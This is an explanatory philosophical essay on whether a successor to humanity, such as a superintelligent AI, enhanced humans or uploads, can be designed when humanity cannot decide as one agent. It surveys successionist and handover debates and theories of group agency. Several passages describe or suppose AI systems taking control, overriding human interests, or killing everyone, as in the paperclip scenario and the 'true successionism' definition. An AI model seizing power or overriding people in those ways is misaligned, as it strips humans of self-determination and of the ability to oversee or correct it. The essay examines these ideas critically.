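# Can a single successor to humanity be designed when humanity does not decide as one?

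## What does it mean to design a successor to humanity?

A successor to humanity is a being, or a population of beings, that takes over humanity's place in shaping the future. Humans might die out, or they might live on beside it, perhaps in great comfort, while it decides where civilisation goes. Since the 1980s a small number of roboticists, philosophers and technology executives have discussed making such a successor on purpose, and some think people should. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls the aim a "worthy successor", meaning one good enough that humans would have reason to hand the future to it.

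Building a successor to humanity would be a feat of engineering, but it would first require deciding what the successor should be like. No parliament or court makes such decisions for all people, and people disagree, often deeply, about what in human life deserves to last.

### The kinds of successor

Writers usually mean one of three things by a successor to humanity. The most discussed is autonomous AI, a system that people build from scratch and that then acts on its own goals. Most proposals assume a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every mental task.

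Others have in mind enhanced humans, people who change themselves or their children by genetic, neural or digital means, up to the point where they may count as a new kind of being. One such method is heritable genome editing, which alters the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that the change passes to later generations.

Another possible successor is an uploaded mind, also called a whole brain emulation. This is software that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain, and its advocates hope the reproduction can be close enough to continue that person's mental life.

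The borders between these are not sharp. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* points out that people already live with pacemakers, cochlear implants and electrodes that ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and that stone tools extended the bodies of the earliest humans. The essay separates technologies that improve humans as humans from those that would turn them into something else. It places uploading in the second group, since an uploaded mind would have no body, would not age and could pass its memories to others directly. Few would dispute that a cochlear implant leaves a person human or that an upload would not, but nobody has found a natural point between them at which a person ceases to be human. Anyone who draws a line has to say which human features matter enough to justify it.

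### Displacing humans and extending them

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that journalists have focused on autonomous AI and overlooked other routes to a successor. Torres distinguishes machines that would displace humans, "like an invasive species let loose on an island", from posthumans, who would continue the human line after being radically transformed by enhancement and digitisation. The human line would end if the machines replaced it, because they would have no evolutionary tie to humans.

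Torres separately distinguishes two views of what should happen to existing humans. On the replacement view, the new beings should take the place of biological humans, who disappear, while on the coexistence view, people create or become posthumans and the old species continues. Torres calls the whole movement "pro-extinctionist", including the coexistence camp, a label many of its members would reject. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out, but bases the charge against people like him on a prediction that coexistence would not last.

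A successor's origin does not determine what happens to existing humans. Enhanced humans could crowd out the unenhanced, and an autonomous AI could run the world while looking after everyone in it. "Successionism" is a narrower term for the view that AI ought to succeed humanity, even if humans die out.

Scott Alexander, a prominent writer on AI risk, draws a sharper distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*. "True successionism" holds that AIs should take over and kill humans or override their interests. Under "handoverism", humans put their own interests first but may serve them best by placing aligned AIs in charge, meaning AIs whose aims fit the interests of the people they serve. He argues that a state exists to provide services such as public order and redistribution, and that people may sensibly automate a service once machines do it better.

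Alexander is right that these are different moral positions, but by the definition above, a handover can also produce a successor if people hand over enough. In the weakest of his five proposals, AI soldiers value democracy themselves, so that no small group can order them into a coup. Voters still choose where the country goes, and nothing has succeeded them. In the strongest, as Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts it in *Handing over humanity*, people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Everyone might live happily under that AI, but it would still have taken humanity's place in shaping the future, and somebody would have had to decide what sort of AI it was.

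The contrast between displacing and extending depends on Torres's premise that an AI built from scratch has no evolutionary tie to humans. The economist Robin Hanson disagrees, and holds that future AIs are our descendants. Some critics reply that this is only a metaphor, since AIs do not belong to the human species and have no DNA. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that "descendant" is a term in the general theory of Darwinian selection, which covers anything that tends to cause later things that are similar to it and share that tendency. DNA is only one case. Human culture is another, and has driven most human change for hundreds of thousands of years. Hanson concludes that advanced AIs are literally our descendants because they are now inheriting that culture.

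Little follows from accepting Hanson's use of the word "descendant". He says that pebbles knocked along by a kicked pebble are technically its descendants, and that a novel is a descendant of its author. A reader replied that people rarely give moral weight to descendants as such; they are attached to particular human beings and to humanity in general. Hanson does go on to say which descendants most deserve indulgence, including those that inherit more of our features and do less harm to our other descendants. But that ranking depends on a judgment about what is worth having in an heir, which the theory of selection does not supply.

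### Why the design is value-laden

A design is value-laden when specifying it requires choosing which qualities are worth having. Suppose a team can build either a successor that feels grief, delight and attachment deeply, or one that reasons far better but feels very little. The team ranks feeling against reasoning whichever it builds. Tests might measure how well each successor reasons, and perhaps one day how much each feels, but no test measures how much feeling a given gain in reasoning is worth.

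The obvious alternatives still involve the ranking. A compromise with a moderate amount of both requires deciding how much of one is worth how much of the other. Tossing a coin treats the two as equally good, which is also a judgment. The team could build a successor that works out its own values, but the team would still have to choose its starting dispositions and method of reflection, and those will affect which values it reaches.

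Ordinary engineering is full of such trade-offs. Technical knowledge alone can't tell engineers how to balance a bridge's safety against its cost, so a client or a public authority with the standing to decide sets the balance. A successor to humanity would affect everyone, and no client or authority has the standing to make that decision for everyone.

### From "mind children" to the argument of 2026

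Early writing on the subject hardly raised the problem, partly because it borrowed the language of parenthood. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected them to match humans within forty years, or by about 2028. Street Tech's review describes a post-biological path on which people give way to heirs with sturdier bodies and faster thoughts, who then explore the cosmos. Moravec later recalled, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, that he had forecast humanlike performance on a ten-thousand-dollar personal computer.

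If we think of AI as a child, asking what to build and who agreed to it seems out of place, because parents do not write a specification for a child or ask the neighbours for permission to have one. Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher who has no objection in principle to machines succeeding us, still uses the comparison when he asks whether parents would want a button to switch off a child who did wrong.

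By 2015 the idea had reached the heads of technology companies. At a birthday party for Elon Musk that year, Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Musk disagreed and wanted to side with humans. Page, who thought a mind's worth had nothing to do with its biology, accused him of "speciesism", an unjustified preference for one's own species. This account is secondhand. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises a Wall Street Journal essay, which drew on the recollection of the physicist Max Tegmark, a guest at the party, in his book *Life 3.0*.

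Two years later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in *the merge* that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants." He saw two prospects. Humans could be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software), or they could work out how to merge with the machines. He thought a merge was probably the best case, because he expected conflict between two species that both want to be dominant. His public position has since changed. In May 2026, according to The Nation, he said that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people and "not entities to replace them".

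In September 2025 Faggella brought people interested in a worthy successor to an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers, and described the day in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Attendees included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that advise the US government. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

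The people in the room did not agree with one another either. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch carrying it, and suggested that if AI could carry the flame further, perhaps it should. Afterwards, a biologist looked forward to a merger of humans and AI that only a select group would survive. A researcher from a large AI company did not mind if no humans survived, reasoning that AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. A successor that experienced nothing would be a disaster on Faggella's view but might be acceptable on the researcher's. Even among people who welcome a successor, a designer would find no agreement on what it must inherit.

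It is hard to tell how many people hold this view. Samuel says it is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told the Wall Street Journal that the believers are few but hold very influential positions. Teslo met some of them during three weeks in San Francisco and thought the view uncommon. None of the three had done a count, and they may all be right, since an idea can be rare in the population but common among a few influential people.

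The wider public became interested in the subject in the autumn of 2026, at first because people feared an accident. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* credits his resignation with setting off the political scramble that followed. On 5 October the argument turned to deliberate succession. Musk, who had once taken humanity's side against Page, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took this as a call for machines to replace humans. The post does not quite say that, and Musk has also predicted that people will live on "like pet Labradors", which would mean that they survive but don't decide anything.

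By November, AI companies were arguing about handover. Madison Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic staff thought humanity would, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with such a handover. Amodei rejected the report the same day, in a post covered in Amanda Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security", and he distinguished governing people from doing tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug. In a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, he said that no single decision-maker exists,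 or should exist, for the hard cases about how far to automate such tasks. Mowshowitz accepts that this has been Amodei's consistent public view but wonders what democratic control of a superintelligence would mean in practice.

### Who "we" are

Altman's 2017 sentence uses the word "we", as does nearly every later statement on either side. Anyone who uses it to mean all of humanity assumes that humanity can make decisions as a company or a parliament can. At present, a much smaller group decides. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, notes that few people have the technical ability to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs weigh heavily in choices that could affect a whole civilisation. Torres claims that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people would refuse rule by a superintelligence. That figure is the world's population, not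 a survey result, but even a much weaker version of the claim would mean that the people who say "we" do not speak for everyone they include in it.

Perhaps a designer could collect everyone's values and combine them into one specification, as an election turns many votes into one result. Humanity would then not need to decide as one. It is partly a mathematical problem whether any method could do this fairly when people disagree about what is worth having at all.

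Combining people's views fairly would still not amount to getting their permission. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes into plans for handover, and the same question applies to every other kind of successor. It is not obvious whose consent counts, since the change would also bind people not yet born, or whether it is enough that people would agree if they understood more.

A successor may not need anyone's consent to be worthy. If some minds are better than others regardless of what anyone values, a successor could be worthy even if nobody had agreed to it, just as a proof can be sound even if nobody accepts it. But if worth depends on what the people handing over the future have reason to value, a being that most of them would reject on reflection cannot be a worthy successor to them, however much it knows or feels.

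## Which successors have been proposed, and what values does each build in?

In *Human Extinction and AI*, the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) present one of the more detailed plans for replacing humans, though they would much rather humans survived. They suppose that climate change or a run of incurable viruses is slowly making the Earth unliveable for people, and ask whether robots could carry on some of what would be lost. The threat has to be slow because a sudden nuclear war would leave no time to build many robots unless people had prepared in advance.

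### Robots that learn from people

Lavazza and Vilaça start from the claim that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, meaning that they are worth something in themselves and not only for what they bring about. Humans have this value, they argue, because they are sentient, conscious and rational. To show how much is at stake, they cite the philosopher Guy Kahane, who holds that a thing is important to the extent that it adds to the total value of its domain. If Earth has the only life of any value in the universe, and human life is worth far more than other animal life, then humans matter more than anything else in the cosmos. Extinction would destroy that value, so they argue that people should try to save at least part of it by passing it to sentient or rational heirs.

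Lavazza and Vilaça think reproducing a conscious mind is a long way off, but they regard a robot that behaves like a particular person as almost realistic. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which the mother of a seriously ill girl wants a robot to study her daughter closely enough to take her place. A successor robot would learn a person's posture, voice, tastes, affections and aims in the same way. It would also receive the person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, since nobody knows how to read them directly from a brain. Other robots would not be based on a single person. They would start from average human psychology, with chosen features added.

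Lavazza and Vilaça expect all the robots to share some traits, including rationality, an aversion to harming others and a liking for the things that humans like. They also want to preserve the pursuit of knowledge, and among moral qualities they give most weight to justice and wisdom. They aim for a society like the present one with as many of its flaws as possible removed, so the robots' makers would train them to ignore or suppress people's antisocial tendencies rather than imitate them.

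The two philosophers doubt much of this. A population of kind and submissive Klaras might not do well, because living together sometimes takes assertiveness and toughness. If sentience matters most, perhaps the robots should copy the people with the richest inner lives, but those might be artists, the old, or people who have suffered a great deal. Robots competing for scarce energy might also become aggressive, whatever their makers had taught them.

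### Whether a successor has to be conscious

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on the plan in the same journal, the philosopher Alexandre Erler (2024) thinks Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too quickly, and that the effort of preparing heirs might be better spent on keeping people alive. Lavazza and Vilaça had also suggested, as a backup plan, that a network of successor robots might be able to stop a superintelligence that turned on humanity. Erler answers that anyone who had friendly AI that powerful could presumably use it to save the humans as well.

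Lavazza and Vilaça also suggested that the superintelligence might itself count as an heir, since humans made and taught it. Erler finds this unlikely. He imagines an AI that gives everyone cancer to find a cure as fast as possible, and sees little reason to expect human qualities in a system that people designed purely as a tool.

His more serious worry is about heirs who feel nothing, though he first concedes that you might survive as one. On a well-known theory of personal identity, you survive as long as a strong enough chain of memories, beliefs and desires links you to some later being. If those mental states can be defined by what they do, whether or not they feel like anything, then an unconscious robot could be linked to you in this way, and you would survive human extinction as what philosophers call a zombie. You might even be doing well, if some good things in life, perhaps knowledge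 or getting what you wanted, don't depend on experience.

Erler doesn't find these assumptions persuasive, and he doubts that many people would want such a life even if the assumptions were true. He asks how many of us would accept extra years as a sleepwalker, with encyclopaedic knowledge and extraordinary skill at the piano but no awareness of anything. He thinks the prospect is no better if the robots are strangers to us. He imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, an AI that plays board games at a superhuman level. They would take science and culture further than ever before, but nobody would be aware of it.

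The sleepwalker is a good test of what people would choose for themselves, but what has value might be a separate question. Kammerer's *Sentientism Still Under Threat* defends the view that phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, probably plays no significant part in what we ought to do or value. If this is right, a robot's lack of feeling is a weak objection to it as a successor. Few people will find that easy to believe, but a designer who insists that a successor be conscious is taking a side in an unresolved dispute.

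Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) reply to Erler in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, where they compare the robots to an insurance policy. People can work on preventing extinction and prepare heirs at the same time, just as a careful driver still buys insurance. This answers the first objection reasonably well, unless money is short. They mostly concede the objection about consciousness. They say that unconscious robots could preserve the human heritage and create new forms of life that might become conscious, and so have value in the full sense. They also suggest building hybrids that connect lab-grown clumps of human brain tissue to digital devices. On this view, an unconscious robot is valuable largely as a caretaker for conscious beings who may come later. Erler had already proposed reading their argument as a case for developing conscious AI, and their reply brings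 them considerably closer to his position.

In another commentary, Walter Glannon asked whether value could emerge from such beings at all. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, respond partly by citing an experiment by Mei and colleagues, who gave chatbots a personality questionnaire and behavioural tests of trust, fairness, cooperation and attitudes to risk. ChatGPT-4's results closely resembled those of people sampled at random from dozens of countries. This is decent evidence that a machine can behave like an ordinary human, but not that it feels anything. Lavazza and Vilaça also want heirs who behave better than we do, so ordinary human behaviour doesn't quite meet their aim.

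### What else people want in an heir

Samuel, who reported on Faggella's symposium, explains a "worthy successor" as an AI "so beyond the mere human, that we'd actually want it to replace humanity". An engineer could not build from this definition, because it describes how people would feel about the finished AI but not what the AI would be like.

Faggella treats the definition as an open question. According to the page for The Trajectory's *Blooming the Space of Intelligence and Value*, one purpose of his interview series is to ask "how we should define and create a worthy successor". His guests have given different answers. The title of the episode with the cosmologist Martin Rees, *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes consciousness the test. In the title of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's episode, the successor is a wiser, AI-powered civilization, so a whole society inherits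 the future.

Faggella's own answer begins with consciousness, but he also talks about "potentia". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, tentatively takes this to mean "the spark of life", and reports that Faggella thinks humans are morally obliged to create a superior species and then make way for it. Shapiro once held a similar view but no longer does, so this is a critic's summary, though he says he finds the arguments compelling. By his account, Faggella values the flourishing of life in general above the survival of any particular species. On that view, the human habits and memories that Lavazza and Vilaça try to preserve have no special claim to survive.

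Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) starts with two stories. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, argue about politics and make art as incomprehensible to us as *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. In the other, an AI with no inner life kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander can imagine judging the real future anything from "basically fine" to catastrophic, depending on which features it takes from each story.

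He looks first for consciousness. He admits that this sounds mystical, but he thinks its permanent disappearance from the universe might be a total loss. He would also be more willing to accept AIs that were clearly distinct individuals, and he isn't sure that many copies of one model working together would be more like a nation than a hive mind. Finally, he wants art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Any capable AI should develop some of these, since even one that only makes paperclips needs physics, but it may lack others. If people make art mostly to show off to one another, an AI with no rivals might never make any, and he suspects that music is an accidental by-product of how human brains developed.

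An AI could have all of those qualities and still fail his last test. Alexander imagines a fleet of aliens coming to kill us and take the Earth's resources. They are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. He thinks we should fight them anyway, because people have basic rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept AIs that didn't replace us by force. This condition concerns how the successor comes to power, so designing the right mind isn't enough to meet it. Two identical AIs could differ in whether they were acceptable heirs if people had agreed to give way to one and the other had killed them.

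### Changing people instead of replacing them

Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with AI, so that humans are their own successors. Alexander thinks this won't happen by default. People have never merged with their cars or laptops, and surgeons could implant a sword in someone's arm, but nobody wants one. His best evidence is chess. For about ten years after a computer first beat the world champion, a strong human working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Chess is a narrow game with a clear winner, so it may be a poor guide to the rest of life, but anyone who wants the merged being to stay ahead of pure AI has to explain why it would.

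The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, whose argument Lavazza and Vilaça summarise, want to use biological enhancement to change people's moral dispositions. They think technology has advanced much faster than human moral psychology, so that the inventions that improved our lives could now end them. They argue that social measures aren't enough and that people urgently need biological help to behave better. This is the most conservative proposal here, because its purpose is to keep humanity going. Whether people altered in this way would count as a new kind of being depends on how far the changes went, but whoever made the changes would be deciding which human dispositions should continue.

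The philosopher John Harris objects that people who couldn't do wrong would have lost an important freedom to make their own mistakes. Thomas Douglas has replied that enhancement can still be justified when it makes people more prosocial. Lavazza and Vilaça think the objection is much weaker for robots, who would never have had that freedom and would have no living humans to compare themselves with. They seem to dismiss the objection too quickly. If the freedom to do wrong is part of what makes human life valuable, then heirs who never had it have missed out on something, whether or not they know it.

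Enhanced humans would at least be related to us, which is what matters to some people. In *Why I am not a successionist*, the writer imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Even if the llamas are admirable, this is a different kind of process from our evolution from apes. The writer would prefer our actual descendants to spread across the planets, even if that were slower and produced less total good, and would support building an AI heir only if extinction were almost certain.

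The case for becoming posthuman usually gives priority to how well off posthumans would be. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, thinks the only morally compelling reason is that they would be better off than we are, and he goes on to question it. This kind of reasoning can also lead to conclusions its supporters don't want. The bioethicist Timothy Murphy, whom Lavazza and Vilaça discuss, considers the argument that we should keep humanity going because human life offers such great benefits. He points out that if other beings could enjoy greater benefits, the same argument could favour them over us.

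### Where the proposals conflict

| Proposal | What is kept | What may be lost | Who would reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that learn from people (Lavazza and Vilaça) | Memories, habits and social virtues | Consciousness, and the people nobody copied | Erler, if the robots feel nothing |
| A worthy successor (Faggella) | Consciousness and the further growth of life | Humans, and perhaps human values | The writer of *Why I am not a successionist*, who wants our own descendants to inherit |
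| An AI that doesn't take over by force (Alexander) | Consciousness, individuals, art and curiosity | Human biology, and art that humans could understand | Kammerer, who would not make consciousness a condition |
| Morally enhanced humans (Persson and Savulescu) | The human species and its way of experiencing the world | Some of the freedom to do wrong | Harris |

Building more into the successor could settle some of these disagreements. A conscious robot that had learned from people would satisfy Erler without upsetting Lavazza and Vilaça, who would prefer a conscious robot anyway.

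Other disagreements can't be settled like that. Lavazza and Vilaça would tell engineers training the first generation of successors to screen out human aggression and teach the robots to behave as people do at their best. Successionists would object. In a passage that Torres quotes, Samuel describes them as thinking it wrong even to align AIs with human values, because the AIs could become our moral superiors. The engineers can't satisfy both sides. If they teach the robots human virtues, they do what successionists condemn, and if they don't, the robots may have the very traits that Lavazza and Vilaça want to leave behind. Teaching the virtues half-heartedly would satisfy neither side. The two sides might agree about later generations, since Lavazza and Vilaça want their robots to be free to adapt to new conditions, but that wouldn't settle how to train the first.

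### Copying humans as they are

Engineers could perhaps stay out of the argument over values by copying human beings as they are, faults included, and letting the copies decide what to do with the future. This sounds modest, and it would stop one group from designing everyone's successors to suit its own ideals.

The engineers would first have to decide which humans to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça think it unlikely that anyone could build billions of sophisticated robots, so not everyone could be copied. They ask whether only the young should be copied and whether criminals should be left out, and they expect the rich to find it easier to get a copy unless the authorities step in. A lottery would avoid favouritism, but choosing one would mean accepting that every person has an equal claim to a place in the future, whatever they are like. That principle is attractive, but anyone who thought the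 future should go to the wisest or the kindest would reject it. The engineers could build an average human instead, but they would then be deciding that the differences between people weren't worth keeping.

Even if there were room for everyone, the engineers would still have to decide what to copy from each person. A woman at eighty is not much like she was at twenty, and at either age she might object to being represented by the other. Robots that learn by observation would probably pick up her accent but miss whatever she kept to herself. The engineers would also have to decide whether the robots should die. Lavazza and Vilaça's robots would last indefinitely unless they broke down. Their makers could program them to die, and Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that this might prompt the robots to build their own replacements. An exact copy of humanity ought to be mortal, but engineers who made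 robots die unnecessarily could hardly claim to have avoided an ethical choice.

Leaving human nature unchanged is also a disputed choice. Persson and Savulescu think our present dispositions put us in danger of destroying ourselves. Engineers who copied those dispositions unchanged into a successor would be betting that Persson and Savulescu are wrong, or accepting the danger for the sake of something else, such as freedom.

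Some designs are still more neutral than others. Copying a wide range of people would leave more questions open than copying a dozen saints, so a designer who worried about imposing on others would have good reason to prefer it. Parents also impose on their children, and we usually accept this, but children grow up among other adults who can offer them something different. If humans had died out, no one would be left to correct a mistake in their successors. Lavazza and Vilaça make this point, and it is part of why they don't want to leave the choice to ordinary politics.

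Lavazza and Vilaça would give the choice to a machine-learning system they call the "ultimate algorithm". The best experts would build it under the oversight of the whole world community, and it would use data about human history to work out which traits the successors should have and which individuals to copy. They compare it to a super-expert, free of the biases that affect human experts. They hope it would choose "as neutrally as possible" and also pick the traits that best reflect "our better angels". But it can't decide neutrally which traits are better, because a machine-learning system needs a goal, and Lavazza and Vilaça chose their own examples, prosocial attitudes and non-violence. They ask for safeguards, including that people can inspect how the system reached its results and that it doesn't discriminate against any group. These might well expose a hidden prejudice, but they wouldn't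 show whether peacefulness matters more than courage.

Lavazza and Vilaça acknowledge that the choice has a moral side, and in their reply to Glannon they accept that there is no objective "view from nowhere" that could supply a universal standard. They still think an algorithm would make the selection less controversial. They concede that democratic procedures seem the most ethically defensible, but they consider a successor's traits almost impossible to choose by majority vote. They suggest that people could instead vote once, to let the algorithm decide, though the voters would then need to agree on what to train it for.

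## Can humanity decide as one agent?

For the worldwide vote that Lavazza and Vilaça suggest, somebody would have to write the question, say who could vote and set the size of the winning majority, and the losers would have to accept the result. A country settles these matters before its elections begin, but humanity never has, so it may not be the kind of thing that can decide at all.

### What makes a group an agent

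A group agent is a group with reasonably consistent aims and beliefs of its own and some way of acting on them. Companies and trade unions are the usual examples. The passengers on a bus are each agents, but together they don't form another agent. Philosophers call groups like this non-agentive.

Philip Pettit and David Schweikard (2006) set out three conditions for group agency, which Holly Lawford-Smith quotes and then revises in *What ‘We’?* (2015). The members must jointly establish shared goals and a way of finding new ones. They must also jointly establish judgments to guide them towards those goals, and a way of developing those judgments. Finally, they must jointly choose who will act on each occasion, whether that is everyone, a few members or somebody they hire.

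For a group to act jointly, each member must intend it to bring about some end, intend to do her own part, believe that the others intend to do theirs, and intend her part because of that belief. A string quartet can meet these conditions, but humanity fails the first, because most people have never considered a goal for the species, let alone formed beliefs about what everyone else intends to do about it.

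Lawford-Smith thinks this is too strict, since one person can often act for a group. Two people could quickly meet her conditions. One person can set out a consistent set of goals, meant to be shared, and a procedure for assigning roles. At least two people must intend the goals and the procedure to bear on their own decisions, though they can sometimes put other projects first. Somebody then assigns the roles.

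Lawford-Smith says that humanity meets neither set of conditions. On a careless reading, it might seem to qualify, because an executive could write down goals for the whole species, find a few followers and give them jobs. But the resulting agent would consist only of the executive and the followers. People who had never heard of the plan, or who hated it, would not take its goals into account in their own decisions, so they would still not be part of the agent.

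The philosopher Carol Rovane emphasizes a group's commitment to overall rational unity. Stephanie Collins (2023), in *Abilities and Obligations*, explains this as a commitment to arriving at beliefs, preferences, hopes and fears that fit together at the level of the group. The group doesn't need to have achieved this already. A cabinet whose ministers contradict one another can still be an agent if they treat the contradiction as a problem they have to sort out. Some people want the human species to continue as it is and others want machines to succeed it, but the two camps have made no commitment to work out a joint position. Collins treats humanity as a clear example of a group that is not an agent for this reason.

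### Bodies that might act for humanity

Pettit and Schweikard allow a group to act through representatives, so perhaps humanity could act through a body that already exists. The nearest thing to a world parliament is the United Nations General Assembly, in which 193 states have one vote each. It has written rules and requires a two-thirds majority on important questions, so the Assembly itself is a fair candidate for a group agent. But except on internal matters such as the UN's budget, its resolutions are recommendations that governments can ignore. Its members are also states, so Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and some governments hardly answer to their own people.

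The Security Council has more power, because UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. A decision needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The Council's main responsibility is international peace and security, which might cover stopping a dangerous successor but is unlikely to cover choosing a good one. If the Council did choose one, as few as nine governments could decide for everybody.

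Negotiators from almost every country can meet at a treaty conference and agree on a text and a permanent body to apply it. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the countries keenest to build a successor would have the most reason to stay out.

Each of these bodies can make decisions, which humanity can't, but none has authority from humanity to make this decision. A board of directors acts for a company because the law and the company's own rules authorize it to, and people have never adopted a comparable rule for humanity.

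### Why a vote on each question is not enough

Even if people did authorise a body to decide, it would still have to combine its members' judgments into its own, and the obvious way to do that can fail. Imagine a panel of three who must decide whether to hand control to a newly built being. They agree that they should do so if, and only if, the being is conscious and a conscious being this able should have control. They vote as follows.

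| | This being is conscious | A conscious being this able should have control | Give it control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panellist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second panellist | Yes | No | No |
| Third panellist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three holds a consistent view. The second thinks the being is conscious but doesn't think that entitles it to power, and the third would give power to a conscious being but doesn't think this being is conscious. But the panel as a whole accepts both premises by two votes to one and rejects the conclusion that follows from them by the same margin. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

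Other groups can face the same problem as this panel. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who discuss such cases in their book *Group Agency* (2011), prove that no rule for combining judgments can meet three conditions and still guarantee complete and consistent answers to questions connected like these. The rule must accept any mixture of consistent opinions, count every member equally, and settle each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. Their theorem is related to Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about rankings.

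A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements. The panel could vote only on the premises and draw the conclusion from them, but it would then hand over control against the wishes of two of its three members. The second panellist might foresee this and pretend to doubt that the being was conscious. The panel could instead vote only on the conclusion and refuse to hand over control, but it would then have no agreed reasons to apply to the next being.

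Requiring more than two-thirds on every question would prevent the contradiction. For it to arise, more than two-thirds would have to accept each premise and more than two-thirds would have to reject the conclusion. Fewer than a third would then disagree with the majority on each question, so at least one person would hold all three views, which no consistent person could. But every vote on this panel was two to one, so the panel would decide nothing under that rule.

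List and Pettit conclude that a group can't become a rational agent just by taking a majority vote on each question as it arises. Somebody has to keep track of how the answers fit together, and the group must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. Rovane's commitment would require something close to this in practice. Such a view is hard to accept even in a committee, and a world body could expect much more resistance if it handed over the future because it had accepted two premises, when most people opposed the handover itself.

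### Whether humanity is like a company

In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) thinks people should sometimes see things from the standpoint of humanity as a whole, including the hundred billion people who came before us and the generations to come. He grants that humanity is "not a coherent agent", since people disagree deeply and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. But he says "this is true of all collective agents", and we still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities.

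Ord is right that companies are full of disagreement, but they also have procedures for settling it. If a salesman promises a product that the board has cancelled, rules determine whose word counts and whom the customer can sue. When Page and Musk disagreed about whether digital minds should inherit the future, no rule determined which of them had humanity's view. The comparison between humanity and a company therefore fails for decisions, even if both have the same amount of internal disagreement.

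Humanity may have an interest in surviving even if it can't make decisions, just as a newborn baby has interests long before it can decide anything. Ord mostly wants to ask what people could achieve together and what responsibilities they share, and he could ask the first question without supposing that humanity makes choices. But somebody has to make choices to design a successor. Even if humanity has an interest in having a good successor, that interest doesn't settle whether the successor should feel more or reason better.

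Ord also compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years and ours is about 200,000 years old. He thinks humanity has a teenager's growing strength and poor sense of risk, but no guardian to help. The comparison is useful as a warning, but humanity could grow much older without developing any way to decide as one agent, whereas an adolescent already has one mind and can usually expect its judgment to improve.

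### Whether humanity can have duties

People who write about climate change or poverty often say that humanity must act, and Lawford-Smith thinks this is a mistake. Her argument uses the principle that "ought" implies "can". In an example from the philosopher Maike Albertzart, nobody has a duty to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds if they can't. For Lawford-Smith, being able to do something roughly means that you would probably succeed if you tried. It is hard to say what it would mean for an unorganised group to try, so a duty placed on one "requires action from something that cannot act".

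Lawford-Smith gives the example of a hundred people who each drop litter into a small lake, on a hundred consecutive days, until the fish die. None of them knows about the others. Each is responsible for some littering, but she does not think there is also a group that had a duty to spare the fish. A successor could arrive in much the same way, through thousands of engineers, investors and customers who each contributed a little and never chose the result. People might say afterwards that humanity had replaced itself, but on her view they would be describing what happened, not identifying anyone who decided it.

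Collins agrees that humanity has no duties, but she thinks it can do a great deal. She argues that a group is able to produce an outcome if each member can play a part in a pattern of behaviour that would reliably produce it. The members needn't want the outcome or know about the pattern. For example, people buying milk standardise its price without thinking about it, and humanity could make the Earth uninhabitable even if many of its members were only trying to go on holiday.

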